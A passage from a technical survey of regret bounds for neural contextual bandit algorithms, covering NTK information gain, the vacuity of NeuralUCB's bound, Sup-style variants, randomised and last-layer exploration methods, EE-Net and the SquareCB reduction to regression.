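How fast γ_T grows depends on how fast the kernel's eigenvalues decay. On the unit sphere in d dimensions, the eigenfunctions of the neural tangent kernel are the spherical harmonics, polynomials that generalise the sines and cosines on a circle. All harmonics of degree k share the eigenvalue μₖ, which for ReLU networks is of order k^(−d). For fixed d, the number of harmonics of degree k grows roughly in proportion to k^(d−2). In ten dimensions, there are 10 of degree 1, 54 of degree 2 and 68,068 of degree 10.

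If we list the eigenvalues one by one in decreasing order, the i-th is of order i^(−d/(d−1)). For d = 10 that is i^(−1.11), which decays barely fast enough for the sum of the eigenvalues to converge. The eigenvalues of the squared exponential kernel, a standard choice in Gaussian process work, decay faster than any power of i.

To bound γ_T, Kassraie and Krause split the kernel into a head, containing the harmonics up to some degree D, and a tail with all the rest. Write A and B for the head's and the tail's contributions to K_T/σ². Then

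log det(I + A + B) = log det(I + A) + log det(I + (I + A)⁻¹B)

The head has about D^(d−1) features. A determinant with a fixed trace is largest when its eigenvalues are equal, so the head adds at most about D^(d−1)·log T to the complexity term. In the tail, the variance at any point from degree k is μₖ times the number of harmonics of that degree. This is of order k^(−d)·k^(d−2) = k^(−2), which sums to about 1/D over k > D. Since log(1 + z) ≤ z, the tail adds at most about 1/D per round, or T/D over T rounds.

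A larger D increases the head's contribution and reduces the tail's. They balance when D is about (T/log T)^(1/d), which gives

γ_T = Õ(T^((d−1)/d))

where Õ hides logarithmic factors. For d = 10 and T = 1,000,000, the power of T is about 250,000. The constants can change such figures a lot. The balance point here is near degree 3, and there are only 275 harmonics of degree 3 or less, while 3⁹ is about 20,000. But the exponent determines the growth as T increases.

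The complexity can grow this fast even with ordinary contexts, such as ones spread evenly over the sphere. The eigenvalues of the kernel matrix are then roughly T times those of the kernel, and about T^((d−1)/d) of them exceed any fixed λ. Counting eigenvalues this way gives a power of T for every polynomial rate of decay, whereas Deb and colleagues write that d̃ depends only logarithmically on T when the decay is polynomial.

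### The NeuralUCB bound becomes vacuous

With this value of γ_T, the product γ_T·√T grows as T^((d−1)/d + 1/2). The exponent is 1 for d = 2 and larger for every higher dimension. For d = 10 it is 1.4, so at T = 1,000,000 the bound is about 250 million, although the regret can't exceed a million. Without a further restriction on the contexts, the bound gives no information about how well the algorithm learns.

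Deb and colleagues reached a similar conclusion directly from the kernel matrix H. They proved a lower bound on the NeuralUCB regret bound that holds for every reward function and every λ, in addition to their result on rewards with a component along every eigenvector. Let κ be the ratio of H's largest eigenvalue to its smallest, λ₀. Ignoring constants, the NeuralUCB bound is at least √K·T times the smaller of 1 and ‖**h**‖/√κ. If k(x, x) = 1, the largest eigenvalue is at most TK, so ‖**h**‖/√κ is at least √λ₀ times the root-mean-square reward. With four actions, λ₀ = 0.25 and a root-mean-square reward of 0.5, the bound is therefore at least T/2.

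They proved a stronger result about NeuralTS, which explores by drawing a random score for each action instead of adding a bonus. Ignoring constants, its regret bound is at least K·T^(3/2)·λ₀/(2 + λ₀) for any reward function. This is about 14,000 for T = 1,000, K = 4 and λ₀ = 0.25.

These results apply while the contexts are far enough apart to keep λ₀ from being tiny. In a fixed dimension, λ₀ must become tiny as T grows, because log det(I + H/λ) is at least TK·log(1 + λ₀/λ) and at most 2γ_TK, which grows more slowly than T. The results also concern only the regret bounds, and the actual regret of NeuralUCB and NeuralTS could be lower. Deb and colleagues' algorithm, NeuSquareCB, avoids the effective dimension by reducing the bandit problem to regression.

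### Where the extra factor comes from

In the NeuralUCB analysis, the bonuses contribute √(γ_T·T) and the multiplier β contributes another √γ_T. The second factor arises because the algorithm chooses actions adaptively. If all the contexts were fixed before any rewards were seen, the prediction at a new context x would be a weighted sum of the rewards, with weights that depend only on the contexts. The noise in this sum would be a fixed combination of independent terms, and with high probability it would be at most a dimension-independent constant times √v, where v is the remaining variance at x.

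A bandit learner's past noise affects its later contexts, and therefore the weights. The confidence ellipsoid accounts for this by bounding the error in every direction of feature space at once, which makes β of order √γ_T.

One way to avoid the extra factor is to assume that h is a draw from the Gaussian process. Bayes' rule then gives the correct distribution of h(x) no matter how the learner chose its actions. Kassraie and Krause analyse NTK-UCB, which uses the exact kernel in place of a trained network, and prove that under this assumption its regret is of order √(γ_T·T), up to logarithms. But the functions this assumption describes differ from those in the NeuralUCB theorem. A draw from the Gaussian process has infinite RKHS norm with probability 1, because each of the infinitely many eigenfunctions adds 1 to the expected squared norm.

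Under the Gaussian process assumption, *Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization* (Iwazaki, 2025) proves an even better bound, of order √T up to logarithmic factors, for Matérn kernels with a large enough smoothness parameter ν. The proof shows that the learner's choices concentrate, so the learner gains less information from them than the worst-case γ_T. This argument assumes the learner can choose any point in a fixed domain. In a contextual bandit problem, new contexts arrive each round and can prevent this concentration.

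### Restoring independence

For a fixed h with bounded norm, Kassraie and Krause instead change the algorithm. They adapt a scheme from linear and kernel bandits, known as the Sup variant, which sorts past rounds into about log T levels and never uses a level's rewards to decide what goes into that level. With σ = 1, each round starts at level s = 1 with all actions available:

1. Fit the model to the data in level s only, and compute the bonus of each remaining action.
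2. If every bonus is at most 1/√T, take the action with the highest score and discard the observed reward.
3. Otherwise, if every bonus is at most 2^(−s), drop each action whose score is more than 2^(1−s) below the highest. Then go to level s + 1 and repeat from step 1.
4. Otherwise, take an action whose bonus exceeds 2^(−s) and store its reward in level s.

The bonuses depend on contexts but not on rewards. Whether a round enters level s therefore depends on the contexts and on rewards in lower levels, but not on the rewards already in level s. Given the contexts, the noise within a level is independent, so a β that grows only logarithmically is enough.

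The regret bound follows from counting the rounds in each level. With high probability, the best action is never dropped, and every action that remains at level s is within 2^(3−s) of the best. Each round stored in level s has a squared bonus above 4^(−s), and the squared bonuses add up to about γ_T, so the level contains at most about 4^s·γ_T rounds. It also contains at most T rounds, and the smaller of the two bounds is at most 2^s·√(γ_T·T). Multiplying this by 2^(3−s) bounds the regret from each level by about 8√(γ_T·T). The rounds in step 2 add about √T in total, so the regret is of order √(γ_T·T), up to logarithms.

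SupNN-UCB is the version with a neural network. In each level it trains the network from its initial weights and computes the bonuses from the gradients at those weights, which NeuralUCB would update. If h has bounded RKHS norm, H is invertible and the network is wide enough, Kassraie and Krause prove that

Regret(T) = Õ(T^((2d−1)/(2d)))

for every sequence of contexts on the sphere. To their knowledge, this was the first explicit sublinear regret bound for a UCB algorithm based on a neural network.

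### What the rate means in ten dimensions

For d = 10, the exponent is 0.95, so the bound on average regret per round falls as T^(−1/20). Halving it takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as many rounds, and getting it below 0.1 takes about 10²⁰ rounds, ignoring constants. In general, halving the bound takes 4^d times as many rounds, so the guarantee has little practical value beyond a few dimensions, even though it is sublinear.

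Real contexts can be much easier than the worst case. Kassraie and Krause ran the plain version of their algorithm, NN-UCB, on handwritten digits from MNIST, with 7,840-coordinate contexts. Over 10,000 rounds, the information from the contexts it chose grew roughly as T^0.45, compared with a worst-case exponent of 0.9999. Over 5,000 rounds, the regret grew roughly as T^0.75. They attribute the slower growth to the images lying near a low-dimensional surface.

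If information kept growing as T^0.45, the γ√T form would give an exponent of 0.95, and the √(γT) form would give about 0.73, which is close to the measured 0.75. This agreement is weak evidence because the exponents come from curves fitted to short runs and the experiment approximated the gradient matrix by its diagonal.

Another algorithm probably can't improve on SupNN-UCB's worst-case regret exponent. The ReLU kernel's eigenvalues decay at the same rate as the Matérn kernel's with ν = 1/2. On an n-dimensional cube, the optimal regret for Matérn kernels is T^((n+ν)/(n+2ν)) up to logarithms. *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (Maran and Szepesvári, 2026) also recovers this rate. The sphere in d dimensions is a (d−1)-dimensional surface, so setting n = d − 1 and ν = 1/2 gives (2d−1)/(2d), the same exponent as SupNN-UCB's. If the lower bound carries over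 from the cube to the sphere, only logarithmic factors can be improved for this class of rewards.

Recent results for other kernels are consistent with this. *Consequences of Kernel Regularity for Bandit Optimization* (2025) derives explicit rates from √(γ_T·T) for several kernels, and finds that they become much worse when the dimension is high and the smoothness is low. For the squared exponential kernel, the open questions concern much smaller factors. *Tighter Regret Lower Bound for Gaussian Process Bandits with Squared Exponential Kernel* (2026) improves the upper bound on γ_T by a power of log log T, and conjectures that a similar factor in its lower bound on regret is unavoidable.

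### Stronger assumptions on the reward

Faster rates require a smaller class of reward functions. Kassraie and Krause get a modest gain from symmetry. They study a network with one convolutional layer that averages its output over all cyclic shifts of the input, so these shifts don't change its prediction. Only about one in d harmonics of each degree has this symmetry. The exponent of T stays the same, but the regret bound falls by a factor of d^((d−1)/(2d)), which is about 2.8 for d = 10.

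Because the bound falls so slowly with T, even this factor greatly reduces the number of rounds needed for a given average regret. If the other constants are equal, that number falls by a factor of d^(d−1), or a billion in ten dimensions. This improvement requires the true reward to be unchanged by cyclic shifts as well. On MNIST, CNN-UCB had lower regret than NN-UCB but a similar growth rate. The proof doesn't extend to deeper convolutional networks, which lack this exact symmetry.

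Smoothness changes the exponent itself. Salgia and colleagues replace the ReLU with max(0, u)^s, where s = 1 is the ReLU and larger values are smoother. Vakili, Bromberg and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Neural Networks*, had already bounded the information gain of the resulting kernels from their eigenvalue decay. With those bounds, Salgia and colleagues prove regret of order

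T^((2d+2s−3)/(2d+4s−4))

up to logarithms. This is the rate for a Matérn kernel with ν = s − 1/2. For d = 10 it gives:

| s | Exponent of γ_T | Exponent of γ_T·√T | Exponent of √(γ_T·T) | Factor in rounds to halve average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ReLU) | 0.90 | 1.40 | 0.95 | 1,048,576 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.88 | 256 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 1.14 | 0.82 | 49 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 16 |

Increasing s from 1 to 2 reduces the rounds needed for an average regret of 0.1 from 10²⁰ to 10⁸, again ignoring constants. A bound of the NeuralUCB form is sublinear only when s exceeds d/2. As s grows without limit, the exponent of T in √(γ_T·T) approaches 1/2.

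However, changing the activation function doesn't make a given reward easier to learn. The theorem requires h to have a bounded norm under the smoother kernel, and many functions with a moderate norm under the ReLU kernel have a very large or infinite norm under the smoother one.

Salgia and colleagues also try to reduce the Sup variants' excessive exploration in practice. SupNN-UCB explores until the bonuses of all remaining actions are tiny, and only then takes the highest-scoring action. Their algorithm, NeuralGCB, takes the highest-scoring action as soon as that action's own bonus is small. If some action in a level is still uncertain, NeuralGCB spends a fixed budget of rounds on the action with the highest predicted reward before it explores. It keeps the √(γ_T·T) guarantee, and it can retrain its networks in batches, which adds a term proportional to the batch size to the regret bound.

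In experiments over 2,000 rounds, NeuralGCB had lower regret than LinUCB, NeuralUCB, NeuralTS and SupNN-UCB on three synthetic rewards in ten dimensions and two classification datasets. All the algorithms did better with the smoother s = 2 activation than with the ReLU, as the theory suggests, but the s = 2 networks were also 50–60% wider, so smoothness may not be the only cause.

### When only the final choice matters

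*Pure Exploration in Kernel and Neural Bandits* (2021) gives algorithms for learners that don't have to earn reward while they explore. With a fixed set of K actions, such a learner can obtain independent noise without levels by always sampling the action with the largest remaining variance. This rule doesn't use the rewards, so the noise can't influence which actions the learner samples.

Let k(x, x) = 1 and σ² = 1. The variances at the sampled actions sum to at most about 2.9γ_N over N samples. Variances never increase as data arrive, so after N samples no action has a variance above about 2.9γ_N/N. With high probability, every prediction is accurate to within a constant times √(γ_N·log K/N), where the constant depends on the norm of h.

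If γ_N grows at the worst-case ReLU rate, reaching accuracy ε takes about ε^(−2d) samples, which is 10²⁰ for d = 10 and ε = 0.1. But with K fixed actions, the kernel matrix has rank at most K, so γ_N is also at most (K/2)·log(1 + N/K). About K/ε² samples are then enough, up to logarithms, which is about as many as the learner would need if it estimated each action separately. The kernel helps when there are many actions and most of the variation between them lies along a few eigenfunctions.

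### Rewards outside the kernel's function space

All the sublinear bounds above for a fixed reward require h to have a finite RKHS norm. Kassraie and Krause call this assumption broad, and it is weaker than it would be for a smoother kernel, but it is still restrictive in high dimensions. The squared norm sums the squared components of h over all degrees k, weighting each by 1/μₖ, which is of order k^d. This sum is finite only if h has roughly d/2 square-integrable derivatives, or five when d = 10. The function max(0, w·x) has an infinite norm for every d ≥ 3 because of its kink, even though a single ReLU unit represents it exactly.

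The NeuralUCB theorem does cover such rewards, but its parameter S then grows as contexts accumulate. The other approach is to suppose that some function with a moderate norm is within ε of h everywhere, and to ask how much the remaining error costs. The usual answer, which Maran and Szepesvári credit to Bogunovic and Krause, is a regret bound of order

γ_T·√T + √γ_T·T·ε

up to logarithms. A learner with the wrong model class could lose about ε per round in any case. The factor √γ_T appears because errors at many sampled points can add up in the prediction at another point. To allow for N such errors, the algorithm must multiply its bonus by an extra term of order ε√N, and a typical bonus is of order √(γ_T/N).

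This amplification is severe for the ReLU kernel. At d = 10 and T = 1,000,000, √γ_T is about 500, ignoring constants, so an approximation error of 0.002 makes the penalty as large as T. Some amplification is unavoidable in general, because in the special case of linear bandits with d features, the penalty can be as large as √d·T·ε.

Maran and Szepesvári prove that the amplification nearly disappears for kernels whose eigenvalues shrink in a regular way when the kernel is restricted to a small cube. Their algorithm divides the domain into cubes and fits a separate model in each. It splits a cube of side ρ once the cube contains ρ^(−α) samples, where α describes how fast the eigenvalues shrink with ρ. The information gain within each cube then grows only logarithmically, which limits the amplification. The total regret is of order √(γ_T·T) + T·ε, up to logarithmic factors. The result covers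 Matérn kernels on a cube. It doesn't directly cover the neural tangent kernel on a sphere, though the similar eigenvalue decay suggests an analogue may hold.

Maran and Szepesvári argue that using a richer model can fail to remove the regret caused by approximation error, even when the error itself goes to zero. They consider phased elimination, which samples actions spread across the remaining candidates, fits a linear model and discards actions that look clearly worse. With q features and approximation error ε_q, its confidence intervals must include a margin of order √q·ε_q. If ε_q falls only as 1/√q, this margin stays above some positive constant. The algorithm then never stops sampling a range of suboptimal actions, and its regret per round stays above zero however many features it uses.

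Their example is the reward 1 − √x on [0, 1] with polynomial features. They give an error of order 1/√q, but the correct order is 1/q, because substituting x = y² turns the task into approximating |y| on [−1, 1] by polynomials of twice the degree. The margin therefore does go to zero. The example works if the peak lies inside the interval, as with 1 − √|x| on [−1, 1], where a classical theorem of Bernstein gives an error of order 1/√q.

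The argument applies to phased elimination, not to every algorithm. If a learner divides the interval into small pieces and treats each as a separate action, its regret per round goes to zero on these rewards. Maran and Szepesvári leave open whether, for some sequence of feature maps, every algorithm with the standard guarantee for misspecified linear models must have regret per round that stays above a positive constant on some reward.

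## Randomised and cheaper exploration: sampling, ensembles and the last layer

NeuralUCB's matrix Z is so large that Zhou and colleagues kept only its diagonal in their larger experiments, a shortcut that no theorem covers. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Neural Contextual Bandits Through Perturbed Rewards*, tested this shortcut on networks small enough (about 7,500 weights) to keep the full matrix. On two synthetic rewards, the diagonal version had much higher regret than the full-matrix version. On classification data, the shortcut did little harm on the shuttle dataset but a lot on the mushroom dataset.

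Several later algorithms replace the bonus, usually with randomness, and most avoid the large matrix. Their regret bounds are mostly no better than NeuralUCB's, and some need extra assumptions.

### Drawing a plausible reward

Thompson sampling draws a plausible reward for each action at random and takes the action with the highest draw. *Neural Thompson Sampling* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduces NeuralTS, which does this with a neural network. NeuralTS trains the network and builds the matrix as NeuralUCB does. It then draws each action's reward from a normal distribution whose mean is the network's prediction and whose standard deviation is proportional to NeuralUCB's bonus.

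Suppose action A has a prediction of 0.6 and a spread of 0.05, while B has a prediction of 0.5 and a spread of 0.2. A UCB rule that adds one spread to each prediction picks B every time, because B scores 0.70 and A scores 0.65. NeuralTS picks B 31% of the time. Once B's spread has fallen to 0.05, UCB always picks A, but NeuralTS still picks B 8% of the time.

With high probability, a UCB score is above the action's true mean reward in every round, whereas a draw is guaranteed to exceed it, up to linearisation error, only with probability 1/(4e√π), or about 5%. This is enough for the regret proof because an action whose shortfall is large compared with its spread almost never gets a draw above the best action's true mean. So whenever the best action's own draw exceeds its true mean, the learner takes an action whose shortfall is at most a small multiple of its spread. Zhang and colleagues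 use this to show that the expected regret in a round is at most a multiple of the chosen action's expected spread, plus small errors. The sum over rounds then works as it does for NeuralUCB.

The resulting bound is of order d̃√T, up to logarithmic factors, when the reward's norm is moderate. It again requires a very wide network and an invertible kernel matrix H. NeuralTS saves no computation over NeuralUCB, since it uses the same matrix.

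### Noise in the training data

Jia and colleagues' algorithm, NPR, gets its randomness from training. In each round, it adds fresh Gaussian noise to every past reward, retrains the network on the noisy rewards and takes the action with the highest predicted reward.

The linear case shows why this works. If the noise has standard deviation ν, it gives the prediction at x a variance of

ν² · xᵀV⁻¹(V − λI)V⁻¹x

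In a direction the learner has explored well, V is much larger than λI, so this variance is close to ν²·xᵀV⁻¹x, the variance Thompson sampling would use. The learner gets the right spread without inverting a matrix. But in a direction it has never tried, V equals λI and the variance is zero, because there are no data points to add noise to.

NPR therefore starts by playing every action once, and its theorem covers a fixed list of K actions, whereas NeuralUCB's theorem allows new contexts every round. Similar actions still require more noise. The noise has to be larger by a factor of √((λ + μ)/μ), where μ is the smallest eigenvalue of the K × K matrix of gradient inner products, divided by the width. In a wide network with one hidden layer, two contexts 10° apart make μ less than about 0.05, so with λ = 1 this factor is at least about 4.6.

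The regret bound is again of order d̃√T, but with a much larger constant. For T = 10,000 and K = 100, the leading factor is above 1,600, compared with 3 in the NeuralUCB theorem. Over 10,000 rounds on the synthetic rewards, however, NPR had about the same regret as the full-matrix versions of NeuralUCB and NeuralTS and took far less time to choose actions. It still has to retrain on the whole history, which Jia and colleagues identify as the main remaining computational burden.

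Ensemble sampling keeps the noise added to past rewards instead of redrawing it. The learner maintains several networks, each trained on its own noisy copy of the rewards. In each round, it picks one network at random and takes the action with the highest reward predicted by that network. It then adds the new reward to every copy with separate noise. The BootstrappedNN baseline in the NeuralUCB experiments closely resembles this method.

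Sun, Wang and Xu (2025), in *Provable Anytime Ensemble Sampling Algorithms in Nonlinear Contextual Bandits*, proved what they believe is the first high-probability regret bound for ensemble sampling with neural networks. The bound is of order d̃^(3/2)·√T, up to logarithms, for an ensemble of order K·log T networks. The set of K actions is again fixed, and the theorem assumes that μ stays above a positive constant. The extra factor √d̃ arises because the learner keeps the noise from earlier rounds, which affects its later actions. Sun and colleagues leave open whether a better proof could remove this factor.

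Their experiments had 50 actions and 10,000 rounds, so K·log T was about 460, but they used only 10 networks, each with layers 20 units wide. The regret was competitive with that of NeuralUCB, NeuralTS and NPR. Each network must be trained separately, though this can be done in parallel. Sun and colleagues found that updates were considerably faster than NPR's because the old noisy rewards don't change between rounds.

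The ensemble size, network width and step size all depend on the horizon T, which the learner may not know. The paper's "anytime" version assumes a short horizon, then restarts from scratch with a horizon about 2.6 times as long whenever it runs out of rounds. This multiplies the regret bound by at most 3.3. For a simpler model, a linear function passed through a fixed curve, the learner can keep its old data and the factor falls to 1.78. The proof for that version doesn't apply to neural networks, because a longer horizon needs a wider network, which has to be trained from scratch.

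### A training objective that favours high rewards

Control theorists in the 1980s used another way to make an estimate optimistic, which was to add a term to the likelihood that favours parameters with high rewards. Hung and Hsieh (2022), in *Reward-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Neural Contextual Bandits*, apply this to networks. In the basic version of their algorithm, NeuralRBMLE, the learner solves a separate problem for each available action a, choosing the weights θ to maximise

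log-likelihood of past rewards − ½mλ‖θ − θ₀‖² + α·f(x_a; θ)

and takes the action for which this maximum is highest. If the data say little about an action, the network can raise its prediction for that action without fitting the past rewards much worse, so uncertain actions do well.

With a linear model and a normal likelihood, we can solve the problem exactly. Dropping terms that are the same for every action and dividing by α, the score is

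θ̂·x_a + (α/2)·x_aᵀV⁻¹x_a

The bonus is now proportional to the variance s² = xᵀV⁻¹x, whereas UCB's bonus is proportional to s. The confidence margin βs is at most αs²/2 + β²/(2α), so the new bonus covers the margin except for a shortfall of at most β²/(2α). Hung and Hsieh let α grow as √t, so the shortfalls sum to about β²√T. The sum of the s² is of order d·log T, so the bonuses sum to at most about d√T·log T. Ignoring logarithms, β² is also of order d, so the total is of order d√T, as for linear UCB.

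They prove a regret bound of order d̃√T for two practical versions. The first runs gradient ascent separately for each of the K actions in every round, but needs no matrix. The second trains once per round and then corrects the weights for each action, using the inverse of the same large matrix as NeuralUCB. The proofs need network widths of order T¹⁶ and T²¹. In the first version, the likelihood doesn't have to match the true reward distribution, so one can, for instance, use the likelihood for binary outcomes with non-binary rewards.

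On six classification datasets, over 15,000 rounds and 10 random seeds, the version without a matrix had lower regret than most of the other algorithms. The regret of both versions also varied less between seeds.

### Exploring only in the last layer

The learner can use a much smaller matrix if it ignores uncertainty about most of the weights. Neural-linear methods use all but the last layer of a network to turn each context into a short feature vector, then run a linear bandit algorithm on those features. Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek found in 2018 that this worked well with Thompson sampling. *Neural Contextual Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2020) gave the first regret analysis of a neural-linear method, a UCB version called Neural-LinUCB.

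The network outputs d features φ(x), where d is the dimension of the context. The learner estimates the last layer's weights by regularised least squares and computes the usual linear bonus from a d × d matrix. It periodically retrains the earlier layers on past data. Retraining changes the features, but the matrix still uses the old feature vectors for past data.

The bonus reflects uncertainty about how the features combine, but not about the features themselves. If the network gives two contexts the same features, the learner predicts the same reward for both, and its bonus for both shrinks even if it tries only one.

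The regret bound has a second term for this kind of error. Up to logarithms and the dependence on depth, it is

d√T + ℓ·d^(5/2)·T·Δ/m^(1/6), where Δ = √((**h** − **f**)ᵀH⁻¹(**h** − **f**))

Here **h** lists the true mean rewards of all TK contexts, and **f** lists the network's predictions for them. The network's initial gradients at any two contexts x and x′ differ by at most ℓ‖x − x′‖. Xu and colleagues assume that ℓ is a constant and conclude that the regret is of order √T if Δ stays bounded and the width m is at least T³.

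But ℓ can't stay constant as the network gets wider. The theorem also assumes that H's smallest eigenvalue is at least a constant λ₀. Because the gradients have length of order √m, this assumption implies that the gradients at any two contexts differ by order √m. So ℓ must grow at least as fast as √m, and the second term grows as m^(1/3) instead of shrinking.

Every algorithm has an expected regret of T/4 on the coin-flip rewards from the first section. If the predictions stay bounded, Δ is at most of order √T for these rewards, so with a constant ℓ, a width of T⁶ would guarantee regret of order √T. Bounded predictions and a constant ℓ therefore can't both hold at that width, and the theorem doesn't establish that last-layer exploration has sublinear regret in very wide networks.

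Neural-LinUCB needed less computation than NeuralUCB when Xu and colleagues compared them on three classification datasets. Both methods used the same network architecture (width 2,000) and ran for 15,000 rounds, with retraining every 100 rounds. The experiments were repeated 10 times with the data in different random orders. NeuralUCB used the diagonal shortcut.

| Dataset | Actions | NeuralUCB | Neural-LinUCB | Speed-up |
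|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statlog | 7 | 19,028 s | 783 s | 24 times |
| Magic | 2 | 18,579 s | 7,263 s | 2.6 times |
| Covertype | 7 | 11,941 s | 3,443 s | 3.5 times |

Neural-LinUCB also had lower regret on all three datasets. This is weaker evidence for exploring in the last layer, because Jia and colleagues found that the diagonal shortcut alone can raise NeuralUCB's regret. All the algorithms also used the same bonus multiplier, 0.02, although bonuses computed from gradients and from last-layer features can differ greatly in size.

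### A second network in place of the bonus

*Neural Exploitation and Exploration of Contextual Bandits* (Ban, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes EE-Net, which uses a second network in place of a confidence bonus. The first network, f₁, predicts the reward. The second, f₂, takes the gradient of f₁ at a context as input and learns to predict the observed reward minus f₁'s prediction. The learner takes the action with the highest f₁ + f₂, then updates each network with one gradient step on the new observation. EE-Net's memory use grows in proportion to the number of weights p, compared with p² for NeuralUCB's full matrix.

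Because f₂ can be negative, it can lower the score of an action whose reward f₁ overestimates, which a UCB bonus never does. But f₂ is trained on f₁'s errors, so f₁ + f₂ is another estimate of the reward, and no part of the score has to be large for an action with little data. A learner can then fail as Foster and Rakhlin's greedy learner did, by abandoning the better of two actions after one unlucky trial.

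The earlier conference version, Ban, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *EE-Net*, proved regret of order √(T·log T). As Deb and colleagues point out, that analysis assumes that contexts are independent draws from one distribution, and it requires the learner to store all its previous networks. The 2026 journal version has an instance-dependent bound of order √T, up to logarithms. The preprint of that version, Ban, Yan and colleagues (2023), drops both requirements and gives the bound as

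Regret(T) ≤ 2√(Ψ*·T) + a term of order √(T·log(1/δ))

Ψ* is the smallest total squared error that a network like f₂ can achieve on the rewards of all TK contexts if its weights stay within R/m^(1/4) of their initial values. The analysis can use any R, but a larger R requires a wider network. The theorem needs contexts of length 1 and rewards between 0 and 1. A rate of √T also requires Ψ* to stay roughly constant as T grows. Ban and colleagues say that this can happen when R is polynomial in T and no two contexts are too close together.

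This condition is hard to meet because Ψ* includes the error due to noise in the rewards. In Foster and Rakhlin's example, the better action has reward 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, so no fixed prediction has a mean squared error below 3/16. Ψ* is therefore about 3T/16 or more, and the bound is at least about 0.87T, although the regret can't exceed T/4.

If no context repeats, a flexible enough network can fit the noise as well, which would make Ψ* small. But then it could also fit the coin-flip rewards, on which no algorithm has sublinear regret, so the bound can't hold in every case where separated contexts make Ψ* small. Earlier bounds of this kind avoid the contradiction by including a term that grows with R, but the preprint removes that term. The √T rate is most credible when there is almost no noise and the network can fit the rewards while staying close to its initial weights.

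In experiments on four real-world datasets, EE-Net had lower regret than linear and neural versions of ε-greedy, Thompson sampling and UCB. To keep f₂ small, the researchers compressed the gradient of f₁ to 10 numbers.

### Costs and guarantees compared

In this table, p is the number of weights, and the bounds omit logarithms and constants. The first four rows also assume a very wide network, an invertible H and a reward with a moderate norm.

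| Method | Exploration rule | Main cost per round | Regret bound | Further assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralTS | Random draw around each prediction | p × p matrix, one training run | d̃√T | None |
| NPR | Fresh noise on all past rewards | One training run | d̃√T | Fixed set of K actions |
| Neural ensemble sampling | Random choice among networks with different noise | About K·log T training runs | d̃^(3/2)·√T | Fixed set of K actions, μ above a constant |
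| NeuralRBMLE, no matrix | Objective that favours high rewards | K training runs | d̃√T | None |
| Neural-LinUCB | Bonus from the last layer | d × d matrix, occasional training | d√T + ℓ·d^(5/2)·T·Δ/m^(1/6) | Constant ℓ, very wide network, invertible H |
| EE-Net | Second network predicts the first one's error | Two gradient steps | √(Ψ*T) + √T | Unit-length contexts, rewards in [0, 1], very wide network |

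The first four bounds still depend on the effective dimension d̃. NeuralTS and NeuralRBMLE allow new contexts in every round, and in that setting d̃ can grow almost as fast as T with a ReLU network, so their bounds can be as vacuous as NeuralUCB's.

A fixed set of K actions prevents this by keeping d̃ at or below about K. But estimating each action's reward separately, without using the contexts, gives regret of order √(KT). Ignoring constants and logarithms, NPR's bound is smaller only if d̃ is below √K, and the ensemble bound is smaller only if d̃ is below the cube root of K. With 50 actions, these thresholds are about 7 and 3.7.

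## Turning any regression method into an exploration rule

The bounds so far grow with the effective dimension because they depend on how uncertain the learner is about each action. SquareCB explores using only the predicted rewards. *Beyond UCB* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2020) proved that SquareCB turns any method for predicting rewards into a bandit algorithm whose regret depends only on how well that method predicts and on the number of actions K. When K is small, this gives much better rates than the kernel analysis.

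### Choosing actions by inverse gaps

In each round, SquareCB predicts a reward ŷₐ for every action a and finds the action b with the highest prediction. It picks each other action with probability

qₐ = 1 / (K + γ·(ŷ_b − ŷₐ))

and picks b with whatever probability is left. It then updates the regression model on the one reward it observed. A larger γ makes the learner greedier. Abe and Long devised this rule in 1999 for linear rewards.

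Here is one round with three actions:

| Action | Prediction | Gap to the best | Probability at γ = 50 | Probability at γ = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0 | 0.832 | 0.976 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.019 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.043 | 0.005 |

The learner picks an action with gap g with probability 1/(K + γg) and loses g in predicted reward when it does. The expected loss from each action is therefore less than 1/γ, however large the gap. In this round, with γ = 50, the expected loss from exploring B and C is 0.03 in total.

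SquareCB makes K predictions and one update per round, so it doesn't need a p × p matrix or retraining on the whole history unless the regression method itself does.

### From regression error to regret

Write hₐ for the true mean reward of action a, and a* for the best action. The expected regret in a round is the sum of three parts:

1. Σ qₐ(ŷ_b − ŷₐ), the predicted reward given up by exploring, which is at most (K − 1)/γ.
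2. Σ qₐ(ŷₐ − hₐ), the amount by which the model overrates the actions it plays.
3. h_{a*} − ŷ_b, the amount by which the best action beats the highest prediction.

The third part is the hard one, because the model may badly underrate an action that the learner seldom tries. Let e = h_{a*} − ŷ_{a*} be the size of this mistake, let u = ŷ_b − ŷ_{a*} be the predicted gap, and write q for the probability of playing a*. The third part equals e − u. For any q > 0,

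e ≤ (γ/4)·q·e² + 1/(γq)

The rule makes q at least 1/(K + γu), so the last term is at most K/γ + u, and the u cancels. This leaves K/γ plus γ/4 times the squared error that the learner can expect to see on a*. The learner plays an underrated action less often, but still often enough for the mistake to show up as regression error.

The same inequality handles the second part and adds at most 1/γ. Altogether, the expected regret in the round is at most

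2K/γ + (γ/4)·Σ qₐ(ŷₐ − hₐ)²

Let E be the expected total squared error over T rounds, counting only the actions the learner played. The total regret is then at most 2KT/γ + γE/4, which equals √(2KTE) for the best choice of γ.

To bound E, the analysis uses the regression regret, which compares the squared loss of the learner's predictions with that of the best function in its class F:

Reg_sq = Σ (ŷₜ − rₜ)² − min over f in F of Σ (f(xₜ) − rₜ)²

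If F contains the true reward function h, then E is at most any guaranteed bound on Reg_sq, because both sums contain the same noise, which cancels on average when we compare the predictions with h. The bandit regret is therefore of order √(K·T·Reg_sq). For rewards between 0 and 1, Foster and Rakhlin also show that the regret is at most 4√(K·T·Reg_sq) + 8√(K·T·log(2/δ)) with probability 1 − δ. With the same regression method, the regret of ε-greedy exploration grows at a rate of about T^(2/3).

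The proof treats each round separately and doesn't use the structure of F. It holds even when an adversary chooses the contexts in response to the learner's past actions. This requires an online regression method, which predicts each reward before receiving it and has a guarantee that holds for any sequence of contexts and actions.

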